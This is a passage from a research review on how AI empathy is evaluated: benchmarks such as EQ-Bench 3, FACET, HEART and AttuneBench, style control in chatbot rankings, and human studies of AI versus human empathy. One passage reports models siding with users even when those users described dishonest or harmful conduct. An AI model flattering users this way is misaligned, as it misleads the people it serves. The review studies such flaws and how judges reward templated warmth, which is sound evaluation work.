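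Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the nine models tested. The models' names were hidden from the judge, but a model may still give higher scores to prose that resembles its own. There was no obvious favouritism in English, where Gemini came seventh overall and last for emotion regulation. In Chinese it came third, both overall and for naturalness, so some bias is possible.

A second judge from another company would be a useful check. Rajendhran and colleagues repeated a comparison of five models for their stories, using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge instead of Gemini 3 Flash, and got almost the same ranking. This makes it less likely that the ranking came from a bias specific to one company's judge, though the two judges could still share a bias.

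### EQ-Bench 3

In EQ-Bench 3, the tested model takes part in a difficult conversation, such as a conflict between partners or tension at work, or analyses a transcript of one. In the role-plays, it has to write down what it and the other people are thinking and feeling before it replies. This gives the judge some evidence, apart from the wording of the reply, of how well the model has read the situation, whether its style is plain or warm.

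The judge, normally Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compares two models' transcripts on eight criteria: demonstrated empathy, practical emotional intelligence, depth of insight, social dexterity, emotional reasoning, suitable validation or challenge, tailoring of the message, and overall emotional intelligence. A templated reply should lose on tailoring. None of the criteria mentions exaggeration or ornament, and "demonstrated empathy" might reward a convincing display of it.

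The judge also marks each model out of ten for traits such as "Humanlike", "Warm" and "Moralising". The leaderboard displays these marks, but they don't affect the Elo rating. FACET, by contrast, includes naturalness in the overall rating.

According to the documentation for EQ-Bench 3, the software truncates replies in pairwise comparisons to reduce the judge's bias towards length. In a separate pass, the judge scores each transcript on a rubric, usually without truncation. Rubric scoring costs about $1.50 per run, against $10–20 for the pairwise comparisons, but it distinguishes less well between models, especially those near the top of the ranking.

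Truncation removes the reward for extra length without penalising length itself. If the judge sees only the first part of a 900-word reply, the rest can't raise or lower the model's score. The effect depends on where the useful content is. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that models tend to express sympathy first and give advice later, so truncation could remove the advice and leave the formulaic sympathy.

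### Penalties built for stories

The clearest penalties for ornate language come from tests of creative writing. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write long stories. During training, Gemini 3 Flash scored each story on a rubric with six strengths, such as voice and character, and ten faults. The basic score is:

`score = strengths - faults + bonus - extra penalty`

The strengths are worth up to 100 points in total and the faults up to 151. The bonus and the extra penalty, each worth up to 8, cover anything the rubric leaves out. Generic, templated language and overwrought language are separate faults, so the judge can penalise either without the other.

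Rajendhran and colleagues added the penalty for overwrought language after noticing that models trained towards the strengths wrote "systematically purple prose". This is more direct evidence than *EMPA* offers that a scoring rule can push models towards ornate writing. But they give no figures for it, and a judge looking for a distinctive voice in a story may reward different things from one looking for empathy.

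The penalty didn't make the final model's prose plain. On EQ-Bench Longform, a separate 12-criterion test, the trained model, POLARIS-9B, averaged 14.5 out of 20 for purple prose and 16.3 for forced poetry or metaphor, where higher is worse. The original Qwen model averaged 15.5 and 17.4, and GPT-5.4 averaged 6.8 and 8.4. Training without the penalty might have produced even heavier prose, but Rajendhran and colleagues didn't test that.

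Two human annotators also found some of the trained model's stories heavy, though they sometimes liked the effect. In one story, a hacker on a first date describes it in terms of firewalls and packet loss. An LLM judge gave the story 18 out of 20 for voice and tone but only 7 for avoiding overwrought language. One annotator thought it had too much jargon, "but to good effect". The jargon conveys how the narrator sees the world, so it can raise the score for voice while also making the language seem overwrought.

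EQ-Bench Longform also shows how a penalty for ornament can go wrong. In its standard scoring, the judge rates forced poetry or metaphor from 0 (none) to 20 (severe). If that rating is *r*, the story earns:

`points = 5 x 20 x ((20 - r) / 20)^1.7`

A story with no forced imagery earns 100 points, and one rated 10 for forced imagery earns about 31. Each of the other eleven criteria is worth at most 20 points.

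Rajendhran and colleagues also trained a version of the model simply to imitate human stories. Its stories had almost no character, plot or coherence, and scored 15 out of 120 on the six positive criteria. They also had hardly any imagery, with an average rating of 1.4 for forced poetry. Putting the average ratings into the formula gives this version about 88 points for forced poetry and POLARIS-9B about 6.

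| Model | Standard score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Failed imitation model | 41.9 | 26.0 |
| Original Qwen3.5-9B | 32.2 | 42.6 |
| POLARIS-9B | 45.7 | 59.8 |

Under the standard scoring, the failed model scored higher than the model it was trained from and nearly matched POLARIS-9B. When Rajendhran and colleagues weighted all twelve criteria equally, the failed model ranked last.

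An evaluation of empathy could have the same flaw. The all-purpose condolence about the cat contains no metaphor, so an evaluator that heavily penalises imagery would score it above a specific reply with one strained comparison. To prevent this, the evaluator would also need to give substantial credit for attunement.

Models that rank highly on EQ-Bench can still draw criticism for elaborate style, even though the test penalises it. Surge AI, which runs a rival writing test called Hemingway-bench, complained that the model ranked second on EQ-Bench used a metaphor in nearly every sentence of a story.

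### Style control in SEAL Showdown

A company that ranks chatbots by users' preferences can apply style control, which estimates how much a stylistic feature affects people's choices and removes that effect from the ranking. Giving users a rubric instead would change what the ranking measures.

Scale AI collects its data in a chat app. From time to time, the app offers a user two replies to the same message, one from the model they have been talking to and one from another model, without saying which is which. The user picks a winner or marks both as good or both as bad. Scale AI found that a reply 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

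Style control starts from the formula that reward models use, with the strengths of two models, *i* and *j*, in place of two replies' scores. It then adds a term for the difference in style:

`P(i beats j) = σ(θi − θj + β·(xi − xj))`

Here θ is a model's strength, x measures a feature of its reply, such as word count, and β is how much that feature sways users. The function σ turns the total into a probability.

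Suppose model *i* beats model *j* 65% of the time and its replies are 300 words longer. If each extra hundred words adds 0.2 to the total, length contributes 0.6. Since σ(0.6) is about 0.65, length alone accounts for the 65% win rate, and the two models get the same strength. In practice, the software estimates every θ and β together from all the comparisons.

Scale AI controls for length, the amount of formatting (such as headings and bullet points) and loading time. Users tended to prefer replies that were longer, had more formatting and took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people associate a longer wait with more careful thought.

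Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. With all three adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was still fourth and Flash was eighth. Most prompts were ordinary questions, conversation and writing tasks, and Scale AI doesn't report separate results for people seeking comfort.

Lv and colleagues based FACET's length rule on the assumption that long replies burden distressed users. Scale AI makes no such assumption and removes whatever effect length has, so if its users had disliked long replies, the same adjustment would have raised the verbose models' scores. The adjustment also doesn't separate padding from useful detail. If longer replies win partly because they contain more help, they lose some of the credit for it.

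The formula would also work for exaggerated emotion or metaphor if someone could measure them reliably in every reply. But it can't detect the effect of a habit that all models share. If both replies in every comparison open with "I'm so sorry to hear that", the difference in style is zero, so users' choices can't show whether they mind the phrase.

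## Do people prefer the replies that evaluators penalise?

Studies usually find that people rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones. Many of those AI replies follow the template that FACET's prompts penalise, which seems to count against the view that formulaic empathy fails to move readers. But these studies compare models with people, while FACET compares models with each other. The owner of the missing cat might prefer the all-purpose condolence to a stranger's "Sorry, hope she turns up" and still like the reply about the torch best.

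### How large the advantage is

Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Empathy*, reviewed recent research on how people perceive empathy from AI and from humans. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, all 19 effect sizes in that review favoured AI, with a pooled Hedges' g of 0.54. This statistic expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings spread:

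`g = (average for AI replies - average for human replies) / standard deviation`

The full formula for g also corrects slightly for small samples. If the standard deviation were one point on a five-point scale, a g of 0.54 would mean a gap of about half a point. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average AI reply scores higher than about 71% of human replies, and a randomly chosen AI reply scores higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

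The advantage looks larger in medicine. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies in which chatbots and health professionals answered messages from real patients. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy. The two exceptions concerned dermatology. The pooled difference, from a slightly different set of 13 studies, was 0.87 standard deviations. By the same calculation, the chatbot's reply would be rated more empathetic about 73% of the time.

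Individual results varied widely around that average, from −0.99, in favour of dermatologists, to 2.08, for replies to patients' complaints. Clinicians answered their own patients with access to the patients' records in only two of the 15 studies. One was the dermatology study, and the other found an advantage of 0.48 for the chatbot, well below the average. Two studies can't establish why the chatbot did worse in them, but a clinician who knows the patient can give a more specific reply than a stranger on a forum.

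The studies also measured empathy crudely. Most asked raters for a single score, sometimes with a question as loose as "How empathetic or friendly is the response?" The all-purpose condolence about the cat could score well on that question. Only one study used a validated questionnaire, the ten-item CARE scale, and it found an advantage of just 0.15. That study covered four common patient emails, so the small advantage may not be due to the scale.

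Howcroft and colleagues conclude that text conversations with AI are unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because the ratings measure perceived empathy and none came from the patients who asked the questions. They acknowledge elsewhere that the effect on patients' health is uncertain.

One explanation for the high ratings is that being formulaic helps a reply. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton compares AI empathy to the "wisdom of the crowd", in which the average of many people's guesses is more accurate than most of the individual guesses. A model trained on many examples of comfort produces something like their average, without the clumsy remarks that people often make. On this account, formulaic replies are common because they rarely offend anyone.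 But a reply can rate well by avoiding mistakes and still miss what a particular person needed.

Readers may also be rewarding replies for agreeing with them. Quartz describes research in which 11 leading models sided with users 49% more often than people did, including when users described something dishonest or harmful. After a quarrel, a person may feel most understood by the reply that takes their side. Most of the empathy ratings don't separate this sycophancy from understanding.

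### How much of the advantage is length?

In the best-known early study, John Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where physicians answer the public. Health professionals compared the physicians' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raters judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to be empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians', and preferred ChatGPT's answer 78.6% of the time.

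The physicians wrote a median of 52 words and ChatGPT wrote 211. Quartz attributes ChatGPT's advantage to this difference, which probably mattered. A doctor who answers strangers for free between appointments may well give the diagnosis and leave out the sympathy. But Ayers and colleagues compared answers that differed in many ways at once, so length alone can't explain the result.

Other studies suggest the same but don't settle the question. In *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), 30 people rated replies by ChatGPT, Claude and health professionals to nine situations, such as giving a patient bad news. Both chatbots averaged 4.1 out of 5 for compassion, while the professionals averaged 2.6. Longer replies typically scored higher. However, the professionals were filling in an online form for modest pay, and nobody varied the length of a reply while keeping its content the same.

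One of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed did vary length. Medical students rated ChatGPT's full and brief answers to questions about breast reconstruction, along with answers by surgeons and their colleagues. They rated only the full answers significantly more empathic than the human ones. This suggests that length helps, but the estimates were very imprecise, and shortening an answer usually removes some substance as well as padding.

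AI replies are rated as more empathic even when they are about as long as human ones. Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, asked GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral to reply to Reddit posts about parenting, relationships and work in 100 to 150 words. A research assistant with training in psychology replied to the same posts under the same limit. Raters found the models' replies more empathic, but all the human replies came from one person, so the result may partly reflect that person's writing.

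The first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues is stronger evidence on this point. Its 27 human writers wrote at least as much as the models on average, yet their replies scored 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations lower for empathy. Length therefore probably adds to the models' advantage when the human replies are very short, but the advantage doesn't depend on it.

We can't learn much from these studies about FACET's length rule, which starts at 300 words in English, because the AI replies that Ayers, Lee, Gueorguieva and their colleagues tested were typically shorter. Readers evidently prefer a 200-word reply to a 50-word one, but the studies didn't test whether they also prefer 500 words to 200.

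### What happens when the label changes

Most of these raters didn't know that a machine had written the replies. Raters who know tend to rate the same words lower.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written theirs. People who believed this rated the replies as more empathic. The effect held across different reply lengths and models.

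Nautilus' *Your Chatbot “Friend” Is Only Pretending to Like You* describes one such experiment by Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors. About 1,000 people shared a recent emotional experience. Half of them expected a reply from ChatGPT and half expected one from a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought a person had replied reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones.

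*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated the effect of a reply's words from the effect of its label. Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply from a person or an AI, correctly or incorrectly labelled as one or the other. Replies written by the AI made people feel more heard, but labelling a reply as AI made them feel less heard. Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Empathy* adds that the label had a smaller negative effect on people with a positive attitude to AI.

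The words are identical in these comparisons, so the drop must come from what readers believe about the writer. People evidently care whether the writer feels what it expresses. An evaluation that hides the author's identity removes this consideration, whereas ordinary chatbot users know they are talking to an AI.

Labelling a reply as human or AI affects ratings of some kinds of empathy more than others. According to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, Rubin and colleagues prompted the AI to write replies that emphasised understanding, shared feeling or care. Replies that emphasised understanding scored almost the same under either label. The other two kinds scored higher when readers thought a person had written them.

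The cat's owner should therefore value "especially if you keep thinking about the door" almost as much from a chatbot as from a person, while "My heart is breaking with yours" should lose more of its value when it comes from a chatbot. This fits Seitz's finding that a chatbot seemed less authentic when it claimed to feel sorry for someone. These results are the best evidence from readers for penalising claims of feeling in a chatbot's replies, but they don't support penalising length or imagery.

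Formulaic wording may do some of the same damage if readers take it as a sign of AI. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports that, in work by Rubin and colleagues, people who had been told that a human wrote their reply found it less empathic if they suspected more editing by AI. The link could run either way, since a disappointing reply might have made people suspicious. In *Empathy AI in healthcare*, the replies that most obviously came from AI still did well against human ones, so a recognisable style isn't always a handicap.

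In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry argues that it matters who writes the words, even when the words are good, because human empathy changes what we expect of a relationship. When a friend stays up late to help you look for a cat, you learn something about how they will behave next time. You learn less from words that take no effort to produce. Desmond Ong makes a similar point in the article from the Association for Psychological Science, calling AI empathy "performative" and "just a shadow of human empathy". His complaint is about the missing relationship, so it would apply to the reply about the torch as much as to the elegy.

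Labelling a reply as AI-written can lower its ratings, but people sometimes still prefer it to a human reply. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 people, who read about other people's experiences and compared replies. Participants found the AI's replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, and still preferred AI to human replies when they knew who had written each one.

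An AI label can even help. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies of small upsets, such as a rude remark, with 3,341 working adults in the United States. People worried less about being judged when their support came from an AI, and this improved how they felt. They also expected little empathy from an AI, and its support exceeded their expectations more than human support did. Favourable ratings from people who know they are talking to a chatbot may therefore partly reflect low expectations. Low expectations of AI can't explain the high ratings from readers who didn't know that AI was involved.

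### Other people's troubles and one's own

Most of the ratings come from people who read about a stranger's trouble. All 15 studies reviewed by Howcroft and colleagues used such observers.

Yin and colleagues instead had people rate replies to their own situations, and found that the AI's words still did better. Wenger and colleagues did the same in the last of four studies. In all four, participants chose between a human and an AI before seeing a reply, then rated the reply they received, which was always truthfully labelled.

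| Study | Whose trouble | Who wrote the human replies | How often people chose a human | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagined | Undergraduate research assistants | 57% | 0.89 |
| 2 | Imagined | Undergraduate research assistants | 58% | 0.83 |
| 3 | Imagined | Crisis responders and highly rated members of the public | 62% | 0.18 |
| 4 | Participant's own | Members of the public | 58% | 0.26 |

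(The lead in Study 1 is for a combined score that includes feeling comforted and validated. The others are for how empathetic, compassionate and caring the reply seemed.)

AI's lead shrank by more than three-quarters between Studies 2 and 3, when the researchers replaced ordinary human replies with carefully selected ones. They also used different situations, half of them happy, so the better human replies may not be the only reason. Still, the drop is a reason to be wary of headlines that say AI is more empathic than people, since the comparison depends heavily on whose replies are used.

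In Study 4, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should reply to each. The researchers then obtained real replies to up to two of these situations, one from a human and one from an AI if the participant had chosen both. Participants rated the AI replies slightly higher, and the difference was statistically reliable. However, because participants chose which situations went to the AI, the two replies they rated were to different problems. Someone might save their most painful problem for a human, and a good reply to that is harder to write.

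People chose humans more often but rated the AI's replies higher, which Wenger and colleagues call a paradox. A possible explanation is that the choice depends mainly on the label, which is all people have at that point, while the rating depends mainly on the words. Another of Perry's experiments found a stronger form of the preference for humans. According to Nautilus, 40% of people said they would wait up to two years for a human reply rather than get one from a chatbot immediately.

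Participants in all four studies also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the human writers had. Replies that seemed to take more effort got higher ratings for empathy, although a general liking for a reply could raise both scores. This complicates the idea that people value human empathy because it takes effort. Readers seem to infer effort from the text, so a fluent, thorough reply can seem effortful even when a machine produced it in seconds. According to the masking argument, warm prose can mislead people in this way. These participants knew that the writer was an AI, so labelling the replies as AI-written wasn't enough to correct the impression.

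The AI had no reliable lead over high-quality human replies on two measures, how connected people felt to the writer and how authentic the reply seemed. Its advantage was larger for replies meant to express concern than for those meant to share the person's experience. Both findings suggest that a chatbot gains least from the claims about its own feelings that the honesty argument objects to.

### Single replies and whole conversations

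Nearly all of these studies asked people to judge one reply at a time. A reply that looks excellent on its own may be the third in a row to validate the same feeling, or may ignore what the person wrote two messages earlier.

In the study by Suh and colleagues, participants rated each reply in 695 conversations and each conversation as a whole. A single reply rated "poor" substantially lowered the overall empathy rating, so averaging the ratings of individual replies could make a chatbot look better than it seemed to the person using it. Participants particularly valued replies that showed an understanding of their point of view and were tailored to them.

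They also wanted different amounts of empathy. People more inclined to manage their feelings by rethinking a situation wanted less empathy when discussing personal or work problems. A penalty for effusiveness would presumably suit them better than most, but Suh and colleagues didn't test penalties.

The main result that goes against the reviews also comes from whole conversations. In *The Illusion of Empathy*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024) analysed 155 text conversations in which paid online workers discussed a news article with either a chatbot (96 conversations) or another person (59). The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, with instructions to act like "a highly empathetic person". Afterwards, each participant rated their partner's empathy.

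The chatbots scored significantly lower than people on every measure of empathy, including whether they seemed to share the participant's emotions, see the participant's point of view and identify with the situation. How close participants felt to their partner did not differ significantly. But participants rated the conversation itself at least a point higher on a five-point scale when their partner was a chatbot, after adjusting for how empathic or close the partner seemed. Only part of the data included this rating.

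The two kinds of study differ in too many ways besides length to show that chatbots seem empathic in a single reply but not over a whole conversation. In the conversations, the chatbots' messages began with "Bot:", so the label effect may explain part of the gap. The main question asked whether the partner had "genuine empathy", which prompts people to consider whether a machine can feel anything. The participants were discussing the news, so there was often no personal trouble to respond to.

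The chatbots also had instructions to write no more than two sentences at a time. This removed most of the length and left much less room for the usual template. If readers like those features, one would expect low scores. But the study can't separate the effect of the limit from that of the label, because every chatbot had both.

Liu and colleagues tried to rule out the chatbot label as the reason participants rated chatbots as less empathic. They had GPT-4o rate the same conversations without telling it which partner was a chatbot, and it also rated the chatbots as less empathic. However, its scores for the chatbots had almost no correlation with the participants' scores (0.06), so it may have rated them lower for different reasons.

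### Changing the style and nothing else

The clearest way to test whether people like a fault is to add it to a reply and change nothing else. The label experiments isolate the writer's identity in this way, but the experiments on style are less controlled.

Lee and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 write replies with very high and very low empathy to the same posts. One post came from someone who wanted to comfort a colleague after a breakup. The "high" reply praises the writer's concern and says a heartfelt gesture could mean a lot. The "low" reply says the colleague will "get over it" and advises the writer not to get too involved. The replies differ in tone, advice and how they present the problem. People who prefer the first could be responding to its kindness or its advice, so their preference would reveal little about elaborate wording.

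The experiments by Seitz on sympathetic remarks, by Ibrahim and colleagues on warmer wording and by Bowes on metaphor between friends come closer to testing this. But none put a metaphor into a supportive reply and measured how the recipient reacted, varied formality on its own, or compared a stock phrase with a fresh one that means the same. The high ratings for AI replies therefore don't show whether people enjoy ornate prose, since those replies may have contained little of it.

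A better test could start with the reply about the torch and compare versions that each add one fault but give the same advice. One version could open with "Tonight your house is a held breath" instead of "What a horrible night", and another with "I am absolutely devastated for you". A third could use "I understand how you feel", and a fourth could be twice as long. People who had lost a pet that day would be better judges than people imagining it, but they would be harder to recruit, and the researchers would owe them a useful reply.

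Participants in such a test should also answer more than one question. If they rated only warmth, the study would miss a loss of authenticity like the one Seitz found. A single empathy rating could hide the fact that people found a metaphor beautiful but no help in finding the cat.

### Does the liking last?

Gueorguieva and colleagues' raters saw too few replies to recognise a template, but regular users of a chatbot see far more of its replies, often about the same worry.

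These studies test repeated exposure only within a single session. In the second study by Wenger and colleagues, each participant read 20 replies, about eight of them from the AI on average. The AI's average rating was still well above the human one, so eight replies from the same model weren't enough to put people off. But each reply concerned a different imaginary misfortune, and the averages don't show whether ratings fell between the first reply and the last. These conditions are very different from those of a user who brings the same grief to a chatbot every evening for a month.

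People may come to like these replies less over time, because a phrase that is comforting at first may sound automatic when repeated. The advantage that Raveendhran and Foulk found also depends partly on low expectations, which should rise as people get used to fluent sympathy from machines. They measured reactions only right after people received support, and they acknowledge that the effects could change with experience.

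Familiarity could also help the chatbot. Yin and colleagues found that people who feel positive about AI mind the label less, so the penalty may shrink as more people have good experiences with AI. Neuroscience News quotes Wakslak as saying that this "remains to be seen". Users could also grow more tired of how a chatbot writes even as they mind less that a machine is writing to them.

Studies that follow the same people for weeks could separate these effects, particularly if some participants used a chatbot that varied its replies and others used one that kept to the template. In medicine, where chatbots have received some of their highest empathy scores, Richter and colleagues found no study that had directly assessed long-term trust.

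## Do automated judges agree with human judgements of empathy?

When LLM judges choose the better of two short supportive replies, they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. They do much worse at predicting which reply one particular person preferred. The main tests of these judges contain few long or ornate replies, so a judge can pass them and still misjudge style.

### Choosing between short replies

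The most direct comparison comes from *HEART*, the benchmark from early 2026 in which people and models reply to the same conversations. Its 300 dialogues come from an existing collection in which one crowdworker describes a stressful situation, such as a bereavement or money trouble, and another, who has had brief training, offers support. The researchers cut off each dialogue just after the person reveals distress or asks for help. For 20 of the dialogues, they had a language model rewrite the person's messages to make them hostile or resistant to help.

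Every model and three people from a pool of 12 crowdworkers and clinicians replied to each dialogue. Each reply could be one to three sentences long. Judges then compared pairs of replies without knowing who had written them.

The LLM judges followed a rubric with five dimensions. Human alignment is whether a reply sounds like something a thoughtful person would say. Empathic responsiveness is whether it acknowledges and validates the person's feelings, and attunement is whether it tracks specific details and emotional signals. Resonance is whether it moves the conversation forward, and task-following is whether it stays within a supporter's role while addressing what the person wants. The human raters had no rubric. The researchers asked them to pick the message that best continued the conversation in a natural and empathic way, and to explain their choice.

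Across 1,125 comparisons, the LLM judges agreed with the human raters 78.7% of the time, and the human raters agreed with each other 79.5% of the time. The same rough conversion used for FACET's judges gives kappas of about 0.57 and 0.59.

On ambiguous pairs, agreement between judges and people fell to 61.3%, or a kappa of about 0.23. The researchers defined these as pairs on which the five human raters had no clear consensus and the judges' scores on the five dimensions pointed in different directions. Some of the drop follows from this definition, because a judge can't agree closely with raters who disagree with each other.

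When the automated judges disagreed with people, the judges were more likely to favour warm but generic replies, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough." The researchers don't quantify this tendency, but it appeared even though the judges' rubric contrasts attunement with generic reassurance. People rejected these replies without a rubric.

Models also tend to write this kind of reply. The researchers sorted the replies by 15 support strategies and found that models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. The gap between the most and least used strategies was 60 percentage points for people and 71 to 80 points for the four model families. Training a chatbot on these judges' judgements could strengthen this tendency.

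Adding judges might not help. Judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed with each other on 85.9% of pairs on average, more often than they agreed with people. They probably share some preferences that people lack, so a second judge from another company could easily repeat the first one's mistake.

The researchers also compared the reasons people and automated judges gave. When both had chosen the same reply, their explanations matched on 68% of the themes the researchers looked for. However, a theme counted as matching if neither explanation mentioned it, so two short explanations that mention different things would still match on most of a long list of themes.

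People preferred the models' replies in 46.8% of comparisons and the human ones in 35.8%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, they preferred the models' replies 57% of the time. This matches the studies of single replies in which readers found AI more empathic.

These results need some caution, because the published description of *HEART* contradicts itself. It lists 15 human raters in one place and eight in another, and either 16 or 18 models. The rules for judges don't allow ties, yet 17.4% of the human verdicts were ties. More seriously, the main text says that human raters never saw the rubric, while a diagram caption says that they used it. If they did, their agreement with the judges would be less impressive, because both groups would have been following the same instructions. Hippocratic AI, which led the work, also makes Polaris 4.0, which came second among the tested models.

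GPT-5 came first in *HEART*, just ahead of Polaris. In FACET, it came eighth of nine in English and last in Chinese. The tests differ in many ways, but *HEART*'s three-sentence limit probably accounts for some of the change, since it leaves no room for the structured lists of options that hurt GPT-5 in FACET. The limit also leaves little room for ornament. The human writers' instructions suggested about 40 words. The all-purpose condolence about the cat has 38, so its length would have been typical, while the elegy has 59. *HEART* therefore provides some evidence about how judges handle templates, but hardly any about how they handle length or imagery.

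### Experts, crowdworkers and the person who asked

An automated judge can agree with one group of people and disagree with another. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared an LLM judge with both experts and crowdworkers. This work preceded their experiment on coaching people in empathy and includes a check on the six behaviours the judge scored in that experiment.

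The study used 50 conversations from each of four collections. In every conversation, one side describes a problem and a person tries to help. Each collection had its own questions about the reply, 21 across the four. Three communication experts, all co-authors, answered the questions for every conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given an explanation of the questions and three examples the experts had scored, then did the same. The crowdworkers had at most an hour of training.

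Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowdworkers and the experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave ratings similar to Gemini's. Agreement varied widely between questions.

| What the rater had to judge | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Crowdworkers with experts |
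|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Understanding the person's feelings | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

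Gemini's slight overall lead doesn't mean it judges better than an expert. Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with one other expert, but compared Gemini with the middle score of all three. The middle score is steadier than any one person's, so it is easier to match.

Agreement was highest where a rater could point to something in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. Gemini did worst at recognising when a supporter had dismissed someone's emotions. In one conversation, a supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different..." The experts considered this dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as something that happens to everybody. Four crowdworkers gave it four different labels, including validation.

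That confusion matters for templated empathy, because a stock validation such as "anyone would feel this way" presents people's feelings as normal but can also make them seem nothing special. A judge that can't distinguish normalising feelings from dismissing them will give credit to some dismissive replies. The judge in the coaching experiment was supposed to subtract points for dismissing emotions, so its scores may be less reliable on that behaviour than on the other five.

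None of the 21 questions covers templates, exaggeration, length or imagery. The question about fluency comes closest to style, covering whether a reply was easy to understand and its language accurate. The experts agreed with each other less on fluency than on anything else. The low kappa may partly reflect a lack of variety in the scores, but the result resembles FACET's low agreement with experts on naturalness. People wrote every reply in the study, so it doesn't test how a judge handles a chatbot's prose.

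In one of the four collections, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies they received. On six of the nine questions, crowdworkers agreed with these recipients more (median kappa 0.33) than experts did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers and recipients both rate generously, which would make their scores similar even if they didn't share any insight. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Either way, the experts' ratings were a poor guide to how the recipients had felt, and an automated judge that closely matches experts may well have the same weakness.

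### Predicting what one person wanted

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) compared models directly with the people who had taken part in a conversation. Eleven adults in the United States held 200 conversations with chatbots about topics such as debt, siblings and breakups. Afterwards, they answered at least ten yes-or-no questions about every reply, each once for what the reply had done and once for what they would have liked it to do. The chatbot used these answers to write a second version of the reply, the participant wrote a third, and the participant then compared all three.

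Eleven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to predict these answers from the conversation alone. They correctly picked which of two replies the participant preferred between 45% and 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Opus 4.7 did best. Five of the 11 models produced rankings that were, on average, slightly negatively correlated with the participants' rankings.

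A model could score below chance if it ranked replies higher for a feature that participants disliked. One of the three replies was the participant's own, and a model that treated polished chatbot prose as a sign of quality would tend to rank that reply too low. This explanation is plausible but untested.

People found the task difficult too. Three annotators tried it on seven of the conversations and got 50%, 63% and 72% right, against an average of 54% for the models. One annotator, who had been the participant in one of these conversations, matched only 60% of their own earlier choices when asked again weeks later. Some of the models' errors were therefore probably due to noise in the human choices, which no judge could have predicted.

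The models were better at describing a reply than at saying whether the participant wanted it. They matched the participants' answers about what a reply had done 83% to 86% of the time, and their answers about what it should have done 77% to 83% of the time. All 11 models had this gap. (Neither figure allows for chance, and a model could do quite well by always giving the more common answer.)

A style penalty depends on both abilities. The 36 questions include whether a reply repeated emotional language excessively, sounded too formal or clinical, or used alarmist phrasing. A model might correctly notice one of these features but misjudge whether the person minded it. Lubrano and colleagues' main results combine all the questions, so they don't show how well the models did on these few. None of the questions is about metaphor or length.

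Lubrano and colleagues also had an LLM judge, Mistral Large, score replies that the 11 models wrote to the same messages. Its scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with how well the models predicted participants' choices. This doesn't prove the judge was wrong, because writing a good reply and predicting someone's preference are different skills, and the participants never saw these replies. But the scores could be fragile. When the researchers gave Opus 4.7 a psychological profile of the participant, the judge's average score for its replies fell from 0.83 to 0.51, while its predictions of participants' preferences improved. They think the format of Opus's output probably distorted the judge's scores.

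The sample is too small to represent chatbot users in general. One participant supplied 50 of the 200 conversations, and GPT-4o mini was the chatbot in 119 of them. Still, *AttuneBench* and *HEART* together suggest that an automated judge can agree fairly well with the majority of outside readers but poorly with the person who asked.

### Do judges notice ornament or reward it?

The best evidence on how judges treat ornate language comes from studies of creative writing. These results apply only indirectly to emotional support, because readers may welcome imagery in a story that would annoy someone seeking comfort about a missing cat.

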